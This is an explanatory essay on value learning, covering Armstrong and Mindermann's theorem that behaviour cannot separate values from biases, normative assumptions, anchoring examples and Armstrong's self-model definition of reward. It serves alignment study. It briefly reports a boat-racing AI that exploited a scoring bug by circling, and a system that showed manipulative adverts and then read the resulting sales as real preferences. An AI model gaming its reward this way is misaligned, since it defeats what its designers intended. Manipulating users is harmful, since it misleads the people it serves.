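# Telling an agent's values from its biases by the agent's own model of itself

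## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

Value learning aims to have a machine infer what an agent, usually a person, wants from evidence about that agent, so that the machine can act on the agent's behalf. Many things influence a person's behaviour, such as a love of chocolate, loyalty to a friend, a habit of putting off dull tasks, or a recently seen number that raises their guess. Some of these influences are values, which are part of what the person wants and which the machine should serve, while others are biases, which push behaviour away from what the person wants and which the machine should discount. A machine that mistakes a bias for a value will help the person get things they do not want.

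In 2018 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed using an agent's model of itself to determine which of its drives are values and which are biases. He was responding to a theorem he had proved with Sören Mindermann, which shows that no amount of observing the agent's behaviour can determine this.

Programmers could instead try to write down by hand what a person wants, but small mistakes in such a description can have large effects. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an AI player of the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles. Copying the person's behaviour avoids this danger, but a system that imitates a person can at best match that person, as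 the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* points out. To do better, the system has to know what the person was aiming at and where they fell short.

### Policies, planners and reward functions

A cyclist's commute to work illustrates the terms of the theorem. Her policy is the complete rule for what she does in each situation: the river path on dry days, the main road in rain, the bus in snow. Her reward function gives each outcome a number for how much she wants it, say 10 for arriving on time and 4 more for a quiet ride. Her planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy. A good planner picks the route with the highest total, while a poor one might overlook a short cut or underestimate how long the river path takes. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and irrationality. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π.

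Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy. If the cyclist takes the longer river path every dry morning, a navigation app might infer that she cares about quiet. The standard formulation, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) follows, looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended it for modelling how people and animals learn, and for supplying reward functions to artificial agents that have to act successfully in some domain.

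The app's inference assumes that the cyclist plans well. Even under that assumption, her behaviour does not determine her reward function. A function that gives zero to everything makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Or suppose a change to the reward function adds 5 when she enters the park and subtracts 5 when she leaves. Once adjusted for delay, the two amounts cancel, and she rides exactly as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states as a theorem that expert behaviour identifies the reward only up to adjustments that cancel in this way, however rich the data.

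Armstrong and Mindermann regard the ambiguities known before their paper as manageable. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent prefers, and an observer could resolve the ambiguity that matters by watching an optimal agent under every way the environment could work. Their own result concerns an agent whose degree of rationality is unknown, and watching such an agent in more environments need not help.

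### One policy, opposite rewards

Take someone who chooses tea over coffee every morning. At least three pairs of planner and reward function produce that policy.

| Pair | What the planner does | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Resulting choice | What a helper serving the reward would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational | Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
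| Indifferent | Ignores reward and picks tea | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

The trick behind the anti-rational row works for any planner p. Define its negative, −p, as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with the opposite one: −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So someone who wanted exactly the opposite of what a person wants, and pursued it in exactly the opposite way, would behave identically to that person.

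For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Even a complete record of a person's behaviour, including what they would do in situations that never arise, therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

A helper that learns only from behaviour therefore cannot guarantee low regret, where regret is the gap between the value that the best policy would have earned and the value that the helper's policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by adapting a bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible, and behaviour alone cannot rule out that this reward function is the person's own.

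Competing readings of the same behaviour need not involve absurd planners, as an example in the essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* shows. An agent repeatedly presses button 0. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to pressing button 1, and another press of X switches it back. The agent might want button 0, with X as coercive brain surgery. It might want button 1, with X as release from tiresome social obligations. Or X might change which button gives it pleasure, in which case the agent is rational throughout. One reader objected that a retractable pen also behaves differently after somebody presses a button, but nobody attributes desires to it. A reply in the discussion said that many human values, especially the least examined ones, do behave like this agent, swayed by considerations whose relevance is unclear. That seems right as far as it goes,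 and the theorem does not depend on the example.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often have data that many theories fit, and they usually prefer the simplest theory. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the same rule would exclude the anti-rational tea drinker. They measure complexity with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

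1. Take any pair that fits the person's policy. A short extra routine, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns the pair into the policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Start now from the policy. Another short routine wraps it in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero. A different routine defines a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for all others, and adds a greedy planner that grabs the highest immediate reward. Flipping both signs gives an anti-greedy version.
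3. These degenerate pairs are therefore only slightly more complicated than the policy, which puts them within a small constant of the simplest pair that fits.
4. Finally, take the pair that a sensible human judge would pick, and flip both of its signs. The program grows or shrinks by a few symbols at most. So simplicity barely separates what the person wants from the exact opposite.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. This claim is a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. A sensible pair has to contain the exact size of every bias and account for details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. It also has to settle questions on which human judgments differ between cultures, between individuals, and even within one individual when the order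 of the questions changes. And nobody has found a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to such a pair, despite trying for a very long time.

The four steps leave one possibility open. If human brains do contain something like a planner working on something like a reward function, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may run through that pair, however complicated the pair is. The degenerate pairs, which need the policy as an ingredient, would then be slightly longer. But this would help little, because the sensible pair and its sign-flipped twin would still differ in length by only a small constant, and both the size of that constant and which pair is shorter can depend on the programming language.

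The theorem makes an assumption about the language. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol "0" encodes the sensible pair and everything else takes a million pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which the short routines above really are short, and they concede that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Their other assumptions mostly favour the observer or are harmless. The observer knows the environment and the full policy perfectly. The person has a finite set of possible actions and always does the same thing in the same state, which is a minor restriction because the state can include the whole history. The crucial assumption is that every rule for getting from reward functions to policies counts as a possible planner. If only rational planners were allowed, the anti-rational and indifferent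 pairs would be ruled out.

Penalizing programs for running time as well as length does not seem to change the result, though the paper only sketches that proof. The result's relevance to practical machine learning is less clear. In an introductory note to a repost of Armstrong's essay on the theorem, Rohin Shah observes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He treats it as only suggestive evidence that the complexity penalties used in everyday machine learning would fail too.

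### Normative assumptions

Observation and simplicity are not enough to choose between the pairs. The choice also requires a normative assumption, which cannot be derived from observation and which selects one pair of planner and reward function over others that yield the same policy. Examples are "people usually choose what is best for them" and "people mean it when they say they regret something". The need for such assumptions is a version of David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

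Every method of value learning assumes something about how values produce behaviour, whether or not its designers mention it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act optimally, or optimally with some random noise. Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume much the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that both families of method in its title treat decisions as the outcome of maximising reward or utility, and that this structure links behaviour to reward. Methods that assume or learn a model of people's biases must also assume something about what those biases look like. Part of the danger is that the calculation still works when the assumption is false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the agent does not decide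 in the way the model supposes, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the agent's.

People rely on normative assumptions too. They routinely judge one another's motives and lapses, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors they did not learn from observation.

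The essay *Normative assumptions* uses regret to show how much one such assumption can do. Somebody receives, at random, either a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Based on her behaviour alone, she might prefer either. If we assume that expressions of regret reveal true reward, then she prefers the sword. She might still be anti-rational, because she might want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail to lie. But if she can also influence which gift she gets, and tries to get the sword, an observer who still calls her anti-rational needs a more complicated planner, one that is competent at getting swords and incompetent at speaking. Simplicity can therefore help separate values from biases once a normative assumption is in place, though it can't do so on its own.

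The regret assumption is still rough. People say polite things about presents when the giver is in the room, and a rule that lists all such exceptions soon becomes as complicated as the problem it was meant to solve. According to the essay, a normative assumption is also part of the definition of a person's reward, so the only test of it is whether people accept the definition on reflection. A commenter replied that this takes moral anti-realism for granted, and that someone who believes in real, independent values could treat the same assumption as a guide to them. The disagreement changes little for the designer of a learning system, because on either view the assumption has to come from outside the data.

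### The anchoring example

Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number that a person has just seen pulls their next price or estimate toward it. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports an experiment in which 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer would count, so they could end up making a real purchase. Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The vast majority still valued the keyboard above a trackball, so the numbers shifted their prices but largely preserved the order.

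A simplified agent makes the puzzle exact. The agent sees an object X and a random whole number n between 0 and 99, and then pays

H(n, X) = ¾ V(X) + ¼ n,

where V(X) is a valuation of the object that does not depend on n. Suppose V is 40. After seeing 80, the agent pays 30 + 20 = 50. After seeing 0, it pays 30 + 0 = 30.

This can be read as a bias. The agent wants to pay what the object is worth to it, but its planner shifts the price a quarter of the way towards the last number it saw. A reward function that fits this reading is −(y − V)², where y is the price paid. It is highest at y = V = 40, so on this reading paying either 50 or 30 is a mistake.

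On the other reading, the agent plans without mistakes but has an unusual taste. It likes to pay a price y that is close both to the object's worth, V, and to a number n it has recently seen. One reward function that fits its behaviour is −¾(y − V)² − ¼(y − n)². With V = 40, the best price after the agent has seen 80 is 50, which scores −300, while a price of 40 scores −400. After it has seen 0, the best price is 30.

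Both readings give the formula for H, so they predict the same payment for every object and every number, and more trials of the same sort cannot favour either. If an observer asks the agent, its answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to make an assumption about whether the answer is truthful and well informed.

The same pattern of payments can come from a bias or from a real taste, though hardly anyone who hears of the experiment takes the taste reading seriously. *Anchoring vs Taste* describes two scenarios in which an agent spends £1 or £3 on a bar of chocolate. In one, the amount depends on whether a wheel of fortune pays the agent a penny or £100. In the other, it depends on whether a film scene shows that the bar contains nuts or that it doesn't. *Three anchorings* adds an intermediate case, in which people would presumably pay less to a rude seller than to a polite one for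 identical chocolates. It predicts that nearly everyone will call the effect of a stray number a bias and the effect of flavour a preference, but that they will argue about the rude seller. In each case one detail changes and the price changes with it, so the different verdicts come from what the judges assume about people.

Someone who only wants to predict what the agent will pay does not need to choose between the readings, because the formula is enough. The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the more general point that observers separate preferences from the rest of a person's psychology in order to satisfy those preferences, rather than to predict what the person will do.

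A shopping assistant with authority to buy for the agent has to treat anchoring as either a bias or a taste. Suppose the agent has just seen the number 80 and the object costs 45. Left alone, the agent would buy it. An assistant that treats anchoring as a bias will pay at most 40, so it doesn't buy the object, while an assistant that treats it as a taste will pay up to 50, so it does. If the agent has instead seen 0 and the object costs 35, the first assistant buys and the second refuses.

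The gap widens if the assistant can also influence what the agent sees. Under the taste reading, the agent is best off when the recent number equals the object's worth, so the assistant would show it a 40 before each purchase. Doing so is useless under the bias reading once the assistant does the buying. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a cruder form of the same error in commerce, where a machine-learning system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from the sales that they really like the products.

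## Defining reward as what the agent models itself as wanting

The shopping assistant needs a normative assumption before it can classify the influence of an irrelevant number as a bias or a preference. Armstrong looked for one inside the agent in two short posts published on the same day in February 2018. The first, *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: algorithmic noise*, drops the principle that two programs are equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. It assumes that an observer has the agent's code, or a brain scan that serves the same purpose.

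The agent in that post values an object by averaging the outputs of three routines, for how much it needs the object, how the object makes it feel, and how the object compares with similar ones. If the random number feeds into the routine for need or comparison, Armstrong treats its effect as an error, because a random number has no bearing on either. If it feeds into the routine for feelings, he finds it at least superficially plausible that the effect is a taste, since a scream heard at the same moment would also have an emotional effect. He is not satisfied with this, because the theorem applies to programs as well as planners. Classifying drives by how the program is structured therefore also requires a normative assumption, and the only reason he can offer for this one is that it gives the right answer about anchoring.

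His companion post, *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: self-modelling*, gives a better reason. It describes an agent with a self-model, an internal representation of its own behaviour and motives, which it uses to predict itself and to plan.

### An agent that mispredicts its own payments

The anchoring agent values an object X at V(X) = 40, but pays 50 after seeing the number 80 and 30 after seeing 0. Armstrong then lets the agent predict what it will pay later. Its self-model leaves out the number, so it expects to pay 40 whatever number it sees. This prediction is wrong by 10 in both cases. Armstrong suggests that it could still be justifiable to treat the self-model as the correct account of what the agent values, and the number's influence as a bias.

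The post only hints at why a false forecast should define the agent's reward, by saying that the agent models itself in order to make long-term decisions. Suppose a shop across town sells the object for 35 and the bus costs 2. The agent expects the trip to gain it 40 − 35 − 2 = 3, so it takes the bus. In the shop it happens to see a 0, will now pay no more than 30, and goes home without the object, having lost the 2 it spent on the bus. The agent based its plan on the figure of 40, and seeing the 0 made the plan fail. Its decision to take the bus did not depend on a wish to pay a price near whatever number it had just seen, which is what the rival reading says it wanted all along, and it never looked for a shop with the right number on the wall.

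The agent's reaction afterwards would be further evidence. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, written a few months later, Armstrong treats regret and surprise as signs of a mismatch between what a person's internal model led them to expect and what happened. An agent that expected to pay 40 and finds that it has paid 50 has such a mismatch. People who like nuts usually have no such mismatch when they pay more for chocolate with nuts.

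Armstrong does not explain how the agent arrived at its forecast, but the origin matters. Suppose the agent had learned what to expect by averaging its past payments for the object, without noting the numbers. The whole numbers from 0 to 99 average 49.5, so its average payment is ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 49.5, or about 42.4. For an object worth 4 to it, the average is about 15.4. This self-model also omits the number, and it predicts payments better than the one in Armstrong's example, but it includes the numbers' average effect. A helper that read the agent's values from it would pay nearly four times what the cheaper object is worth to the agent. So a self-model that omits a bias is a good guide to values only if it also represents what the object is worth to the agent, which Armstrong's example assumes.

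### An agent that blocks the number

Armstrong then gives the agent a chance to act on what it knows. Before the number appears, the agent can take an action that stops its later self from seeing it, or it can let things proceed as normal. Sometimes the agent is aware of the number's effect on it and sometimes it is not. Whenever it is aware, it blocks the number. When it is unaware, it does nothing. If an agent that has seen no number simply pays V, the case comes out like this for a number of 80:

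| What the agent knows | What it expects to pay after an 80 | What it does beforehand | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the number's effect | 40 | Nothing | 50 |
| The number's effect | 50 | Blocks the number | 40 |

Armstrong is firmer here, calling it "very justifiable" to see the agent as opposing the anchoring effect in itself, and so to class the effect as a bias. Comparing the two rows shows that the agent acts against the effect whenever it knows about it, so ignorance explains its inaction better than contentment with letting numbers move it. The verdict also no longer depends on a mistake, because the agent that blocks the number has correctly predicted its own behaviour.

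Still, blocking fits the taste reading better than Armstrong's post suggests. The reward function for that reading was −¾(y − V)² − ¼(y − n)², where y is the price paid. After the agent sees n, the best price scores −(3/16)(n − V)², which is −300 when n is 80 or 0 and is never above 0. If no number appears, the agent has nothing to match, and on the natural assumption that the second term then drops out, it pays 40 and scores 0. An agent with a genuine taste for matching numbers would therefore also do well to block them, once it knew about the taste. Similarly, a person who hates refusing a friend may avoid that friend on moving day without thinking of friendship as a bias.

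Another offer, which does not appear in Armstrong's post, would separate the two readings. The agent could be allowed to commit in advance to a price of 40 while still seeing the number. If anchoring is a bias, the agent should accept, because 40 is what it wants to pay. If anchoring is a taste, the agent should refuse, because after it sees an 80, its usual price of 50 scores better than 40. Blocking the number shows that the agent would rather not see it, but Armstrong's argument also needs the agent to prefer not being moved by the number when it does see it. The same ambiguity can arise when real people restrict their own later choices.

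Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to both tests. Blocking the number and committing to a price are parts of the agent's policy, and every reward function is still compatible with the policy when they are included. An observer could still claim that the agent loves matching numbers but has a planner with an irrational aversion to them. The tests make such readings seem contrived only to someone who already assumes that agents mostly act sensibly on what they know, which is also a normative assumption.

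### The definition

Armstrong draws a general rule from the two cases. He assumes the agent has a model of which parts of its behaviour come from values and which from biases. He then defines the agent's reward as whatever reward it models itself as having.

He states the rule in words, but it is easy to write in terms of planners and reward functions. If the agent's self-model contains a planner p̂ and a reward function R̂, the definition takes R̂ as the agent's true reward function. Some planner maps any given reward function to any given policy, so there is always a planner p that maps R̂ to the agent's actual behaviour. The flaws in p are the agent's biases. For the anchoring agent, R̂ is −(y − V)², and p shifts the price a quarter of the way towards the last number seen.

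Armstrong's definition looks circular because the word "reward" appears on both sides, but it works as long as an observer can find out what reward the agent models itself as having without first knowing what its reward is. A chess club could likewise define its captain as whoever the members regard as captain, because anyone can find out whom the members have in mind without first knowing who the captain is.

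What an agent models itself as wanting can also differ from what it reports. In his 2021 post *What are biases, anyway*, Armstrong distinguishes between preferences an observer deduces from actions by assuming full rationality, preferences people state, and preferences as internal mental judgements. The self-model definition concerns the internal judgements, so a person's statements are evidence about their values, and some statements are better evidence than others. His example is that a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than a worker with a precarious job speaking on stage in front of the whole office. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, the sequel to the post on regret, he says the advantage of a definition over a collection of methods is that a definition indicates when a particular method has stopped working.

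Armstrong claims that the definition has a philosophical justification, whereas his earlier argument from wiring was ad hoc. He gave part of the case for this later, arguing that regret, sincere statements and the structure of the agent's program are all ways of getting at the same thing, the internal models people use to judge themselves and one another. That explains why such different assumptions might belong together, but it doesn't show that an agent's self-model should settle what the agent wants. In February 2018 Armstrong left open whether the definition was justified, how an observer could get access to a self-model, and what to do about the self-model's errors and contradictions. A month later he turned to contradictory values in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, where he acknowledged that his posts until then had assumed that values were complete and consistent.

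The definition lets an agent be wrong about what it will do, but not about what it wants. The agent that mispredicts its payments is useful to Armstrong because its self-model is wrong about how much it will pay. If the self-model instead put the object's worth to the agent at 60 when everything else about the agent pointed to 40, the definition, taken literally, would make 60 correct, because the agent wants whatever it models itself as wanting. Anyone who thinks that people sometimes misjudge their own desires will need to amend the definition or restrict which self-models it covers.

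### Omission and opposition

Armstrong lists no conditions under which the agent's self-model should determine whether a drive is a value or a bias, but three features of his blocking case seem necessary: the self-model guides the agent's choices, the agent knows about the drive, and the agent opposes the drive once it knows.

It matters whether a self-model guides behaviour, because an agent can sincerely believe its self-model without acting on it. Armstrong's *Using lying to detect human values* (March 2018) restates his definition for human beings, and a reader replied by describing people who truly believed that they were kind and loved animals, but overlooked everything they did that suggested otherwise. If the belief never affects what these people buy, eat or plan, a helper has little reason to rank it above the rest of their behaviour. The agent on the bus differs because its estimate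 of 40 decided whether it made the trip.

The agent also has to know about the drive and roughly how it works, because an agent that blames the wrong influence will oppose the wrong one. Knowing about the drive is not enough if the agent doesn't oppose it. Plenty of people know that they would pay less to a rude seller than to a polite one, the disputed case in *Three anchorings*, and some of them fully intend to, so they have the drive in their self-model and are content to keep it.

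Much of the difficulty lies with drives that the self-model leaves out. In 2019, Armstrong turned omission into a formal criterion in *Anchoring vs taste*, the post about a film scene that changes what an agent pays for chocolate. The agent has two parts. A modeller selects the considerations that matter and sends them to an assessor, which returns a price. The assessor also receives the film directly, so the film can change the price without any message from the modeller. When the scene shows a wheel of fortune, the modeller sends only a request to price the chocolate bar. When the scene shows whether the bar has nuts, the modeller sends the same request along with that fact. Armstrong then makes the normative assumption that a key variable the modeller does not pass on is irrelevant to the agent's reward. It follows that the wheel's influence is a bias and the liking for nuts is probably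 a preference.

He also describes an agent that behaves identically but whose modeller transmits the result of the wheel and nothing about the nuts. Under the same assumption, this agent has a real preference about the wheel and an irrational bias about nuts. Armstrong accepts this conclusion but says he would not call the agent human.

Omission from the self-model is a weak basis for calling an influence a bias, because an agent can leave out a real value through ignorance. A man might sing in a choir every week and think he goes for the music, when he really goes because an old friend sits next to him. His self-model predicts that he would enjoy any choir of the same standard. By the omission criterion, the friend's influence is a bias, and a helper that discounts it might move him to a slightly better choir nearer home, where he would be bored without knowing why. If somebody then pointed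 out the reason, he would go back to the old choir rather than try to resist his friend's influence.

The singer and the unaware anchoring agent both mispredict themselves because their self-models leave out something that moves them. They differ in how they respond when they find out, so an omitted drive should not be classified as a value or a bias until there is some evidence about that response. This makes Armstrong's first case much weaker on its own. Readers agree that the unaware agent has a bias, but they may well agree because they are sure what it would do if it knew, and only the blocking case provides that information. The natural test for a helper would be to tell the agent about the drive and watch what it does, although the helper's wording could affect the result.

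### The same problem one level up

A more serious objection is that a self-model may contain only forecasts of behaviour. The agent that mispredicts its payments forecasts that it will pay 40 whatever the number. A complete forecast of behaviour is a policy, even if the agent does not follow it, and no policy determines a reward function. Like the choice of tea over coffee, the forecast fits an agent that thinks of itself as planning well, as pursuing the opposite of what it wants, or as ignoring what it wants.

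An observer who picks the sensible description assumes that the agent thinks of itself as a good planner. This is the assumption that standard inverse reinforcement learning makes about what people do, applied instead to what the agent expects to do.

The assumption gives strange results when the agent learns more about itself. An agent that knows about its anchoring forecasts that it will pay 50 after seeing the number 80 and 30 after seeing 0. An observer who assumes that this forecast comes from a good planner will conclude that the agent values matching numbers, and so will mistake a bias for a value because the agent has discovered it. Once the self-model predicts the agent perfectly, the forecast is identical to the policy, so it gives the observer no more information than the agent's behaviour, which could not separate values from biases. The definition therefore cannot work if the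 self-model contains only predictions.

Armstrong's wording avoids this, because he assumes that the self-model already represents which drives are values and which are biases. The fragments of such models that he lists in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* go well beyond forecasts to include thoughts such as "I want chocolate now" and "I'm irrational around them", and judgements that one action or outcome is better than another. An agent with thoughts like these can correctly predict that it will pay 50 and still count 10 of that as a mistake. But the case of the mistaken prediction doesn't show that the agent has such thoughts, so it supports the definition only if the reader assumes that the agent has them.

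A sceptic can ask what makes an internal state a judgement that something is bad. An observer might find a state in the agent's brain that accompanies the pull of the number and label it "disapproval". The label proves nothing, and Armstrong agrees that swapping the names of the three routines should not change his conclusions about them. He would identify each part by what it does in other circumstances. But the sceptic can reinterpret the behaviour of the parts in the same way as the behaviour of the whole agent. If "disapproval" is really approval, and the process that acts on it pursues whatever the agent disapproves of, every part of the brain works exactly as before.

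One reader of the algorithmic-noise post doubted for the opposite reason that looking inside was worthwhile. He suspected that enough varied inputs would always expose a difference in structure, and he wasn't sure he would care about a difference that never showed up in behaviour. Armstrong replied that exposing the difference is easy in a clean toy example but much harder in a messy one. He hoped that in practice behaviour and brain evidence together would reveal more than behaviour alone, though a superintelligent observer able to analyse every hypothetical situation might learn just as much from behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of brain scans as a practical aid, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's question about meaning.

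The best reply to the sceptic is to accept that logic cannot end the regress and to end it with a decision. The self-model definition is itself a normative assumption, but it replaces a question that no amount of behaviour can answer with one about human psychology. Armstrong argued along these lines when a critic doubted that the relevant judgements could be identified. He answered that the task is to find out how people model their own situations and what they rate as better or worse within those models, and that neuroscience already offers some insight into this.

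Ordinary psychology gives him some support. If we can doubt whether a mental state means "I want chocolate" or its opposite, we can equally doubt whether it is about chocolate at all, yet psychologists still attribute beliefs and memories to people. The comparison is limited, however, because someone trying to help a person can't ignore these doubts the way a psychologist who only wants to make predictions can.

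Armstrong does not claim to have closed this gap. When a reader of the self-modelling post suggested that it may be fundamentally indeterminate whether some drives are values or biases, he agreed that it was indeterminate in principle, but added that people can make some good judgements in practice. He is optimistic mainly because people often agree on these judgements, as they do that anchoring on an irrelevant number is a bias. He supposes they agree because evolution reused people's models of themselves for interpreting others, and these models are broadly similar from person to person. He offers no evidence for this evolutionary history, and people would also agree if they all shared the same mistaken theory of the mind. But if the test of a normative assumption is whether people accept it on reflection, wide agreement about anchoring counts in the definition's favour.

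Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved the theorem, warn that an observer cannot "simply" adopt people's assessments of their own rationality, because those assessments change with people's history and with how somebody presents the issue. They cite experiments from 1974 in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants for one answer to a puzzle about choice, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. People would probably still judge anchoring on a stray number to be a bias under this kind of pressure, since few would defend it however somebody put the question. The rude seller is a harder case, because a customer may think the lower offer petty in the morning and well deserved by the afternoon, and a helper that consults the self-model at both times will infer two different reward functions.

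## Finding the self-model inside the agent

If an agent's reward is whatever it models itself as wanting, a helper needs a way to read that model. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong sorts the methods into three groups. A helper can examine the model directly in the agent's code or brain, watch for regret and surprise, or treat some of the agent's statements, made in the right circumstances, as roughly true reports of the model's contents.

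A helper that looks inside two agents can reach different verdicts on them even if they behave identically. Regret and statements are behaviour, so a helper that judges by these will reach the same verdict on both agents, once somebody has decided what counts as regret and when people tend to be honest. Armstrong expects whoever decides this to rely on introspection and their own model of other people. So all of these methods need a normative assumption.

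### Following the number through the wiring

Armstrong first tried looking inside the agent in his post on algorithmic noise, *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*. The anchoring agent in that post averages the outputs of its routines for need, feelings and comparison with similar objects. Armstrong draws four diagrams of how information flows through this agent. All four versions pay the same prices but differ in where the anchoring number enters.

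In diagrams (a) and (b), the number feeds into the routines for comparison and need, where it is irrelevant, so Armstrong classifies anchoring as a bias. In diagram (d), it feeds into the routine for feelings, which he takes as weak evidence for a taste. He regards diagram (c) as neutral. If the number entered only at the final averaging, an observer would learn nothing from the wiring, because there would be no subject for the number to be relevant or irrelevant to.

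A reader asked whether this meant that the agent's true reward is its feelings and everything else is planning. Armstrong said no, because the feelings routine represents only short-term feelings. Still, the test readily counts influences that work through feelings as values. Pleasant music in an advertisement works through feelings, but few people would want a shopping assistant to treat the music's effect on the price as a preference.

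Armstrong would like a general procedure that finds noise of this kind, trims it out of the reward and assigns it to the planner. Trimming is difficult because deleting the noise can leave the wrong value. Suppose each routine outputs three-quarters of the object's worth, and the routine for need also adds three-quarters of the number. For an object worth 40 and a number of 80, the routines output 30, 30 and 90, which average 50. If the helper deletes the 60 that came from the number, the average falls to 30. But the object is worth 40 to the agent, and it pays 30 when it sees a 0. The helper therefore has to know what the agent would do if it saw no number, and the diagram does not show that.

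### Labelling the parts

The verdicts also depend on knowing which routine is which. In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Some of his terms come from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of systems from their inputs and outputs. With black-box knowledge, an observer can predict what the agent will do in any circumstances. With white-box knowledge, the observer also knows the algorithm, including its modules and how they connect. Structured white-box knowledge adds what each module means, for example that one holds beliefs, another holds preferences and a third selects actions.

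A preference for simplicity helps a lot in choosing between algorithms that produce the same behaviour, but it doesn't help in labelling their modules. If the labels are erased from a diagram of an agent with modules for beliefs, preferences and action selection, an observer can put "beliefs" and "preferences" back the wrong way round without changing the diagram's shape. The observer can also redraw the boundaries so that the first two modules only pass information along and the action selector contains the rest of the agent. The result is almost exactly the indifferent planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which ignores its reward function. It is also simpler than a sensible division, because nobody has to specify where one module ends and the next begins.

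The same freedom explains why the impossibility result still holds for algorithms. Many different programs can carry out the same planner. Replacing planners with programs adds detail, but every unwanted planner, including the anti-rational and indifferent ones, still has at least one program that carries it out. Having the agent's actual code doesn't remove the problem, because the code isn't already divided into a planner and a reward function.

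Armstrong proposes making the concept of a preference so rich that few things in the agent could fit it. For instance, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so new observations should alter the preferences module less. Sudden changes in preference tend to accompany personal crises, and a red face and shouting are signs of anger. Each of these assumptions rules out some ways of labelling the agent's parts. People have to supply the assumptions because observation alone can provide at most white-box knowledge. A few are enough in Armstrong's optimistic scenario, but in his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled in the brain that even many examples cannot separate them.

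One commenter asked whether preferences are part of the agent at all, or something that onlookers calculate from its parts and the agent itself never does. Someone replied, agreeing that people use preferences to interpret robots and one another. Another commenter thought that any good description of an agent would need preferences. For example, it is easier to explain what happens when two hockey teams switch sides if you know what each team is trying to do. The answer was that separating preferences from the rest of an agent comes easily to humans, who already have a theory of mind, but might not to an observer without one.

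The doubt about whether preferences exist inside the agent is less damaging to the self-model definition than to a general search for preferences. The agent that takes a bus across town because it expects to pay 40 must contain something that represents the 40 and guides the plan, however an observer interprets it. But the observer still has to decide which model in the agent's brain is its model of itself. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a critic pointed out that someone who models another person also has that person's judgements in their own head. If Alice imagines how her brother would react to a job offer, her brain may contain the judgement "this job is dreadful" even though she would love to take it, so the observer needs an assumption about which judgements are hers.

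The same critic asked how far reflexes embody values. Armstrong answered that he did not currently see reflexes as values, though he would count what people think of their own reflexes. The critic also predicted that most neuroscientists would say nobody could extract such models from a brain now or within ten years. Armstrong admitted that he might have been "a bit glib" about neuroscience and placed direct brain-reading towards the science-fiction end of his proposals. He was still fairly sure that neuroscience could establish narrower facts, such as that people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias.

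### What the modeller passes on

Armstrong's 2019 chocolate bar example uses a different internal test, based on what information the agent's modeller passes to its assessor. Both components receive the film as input, and the modeller then requests a price from the assessor. Armstrong assumes that a key variable is irrelevant to reward if the modeller leaves it out. This assumption leads to opposite conclusions about the human-like agent and an agent that behaves identically but whose modeller passes on the other variable.

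| Agent | What varies in the film | Price | What the modeller sends with the question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | A wheel gives a penny or £100 | £1 or £3 | Nothing | Bias |
| Human-like | The bar has no nuts or has nuts | £1 or £3 | Whether there are nuts | Probably a preference |
| Reversed | A wheel gives a penny or £100 | £1 or £3 | Which amount the wheel gave | Preference |
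| Reversed | The bar has no nuts or has nuts | £1 or £3 | Nothing | Bias |

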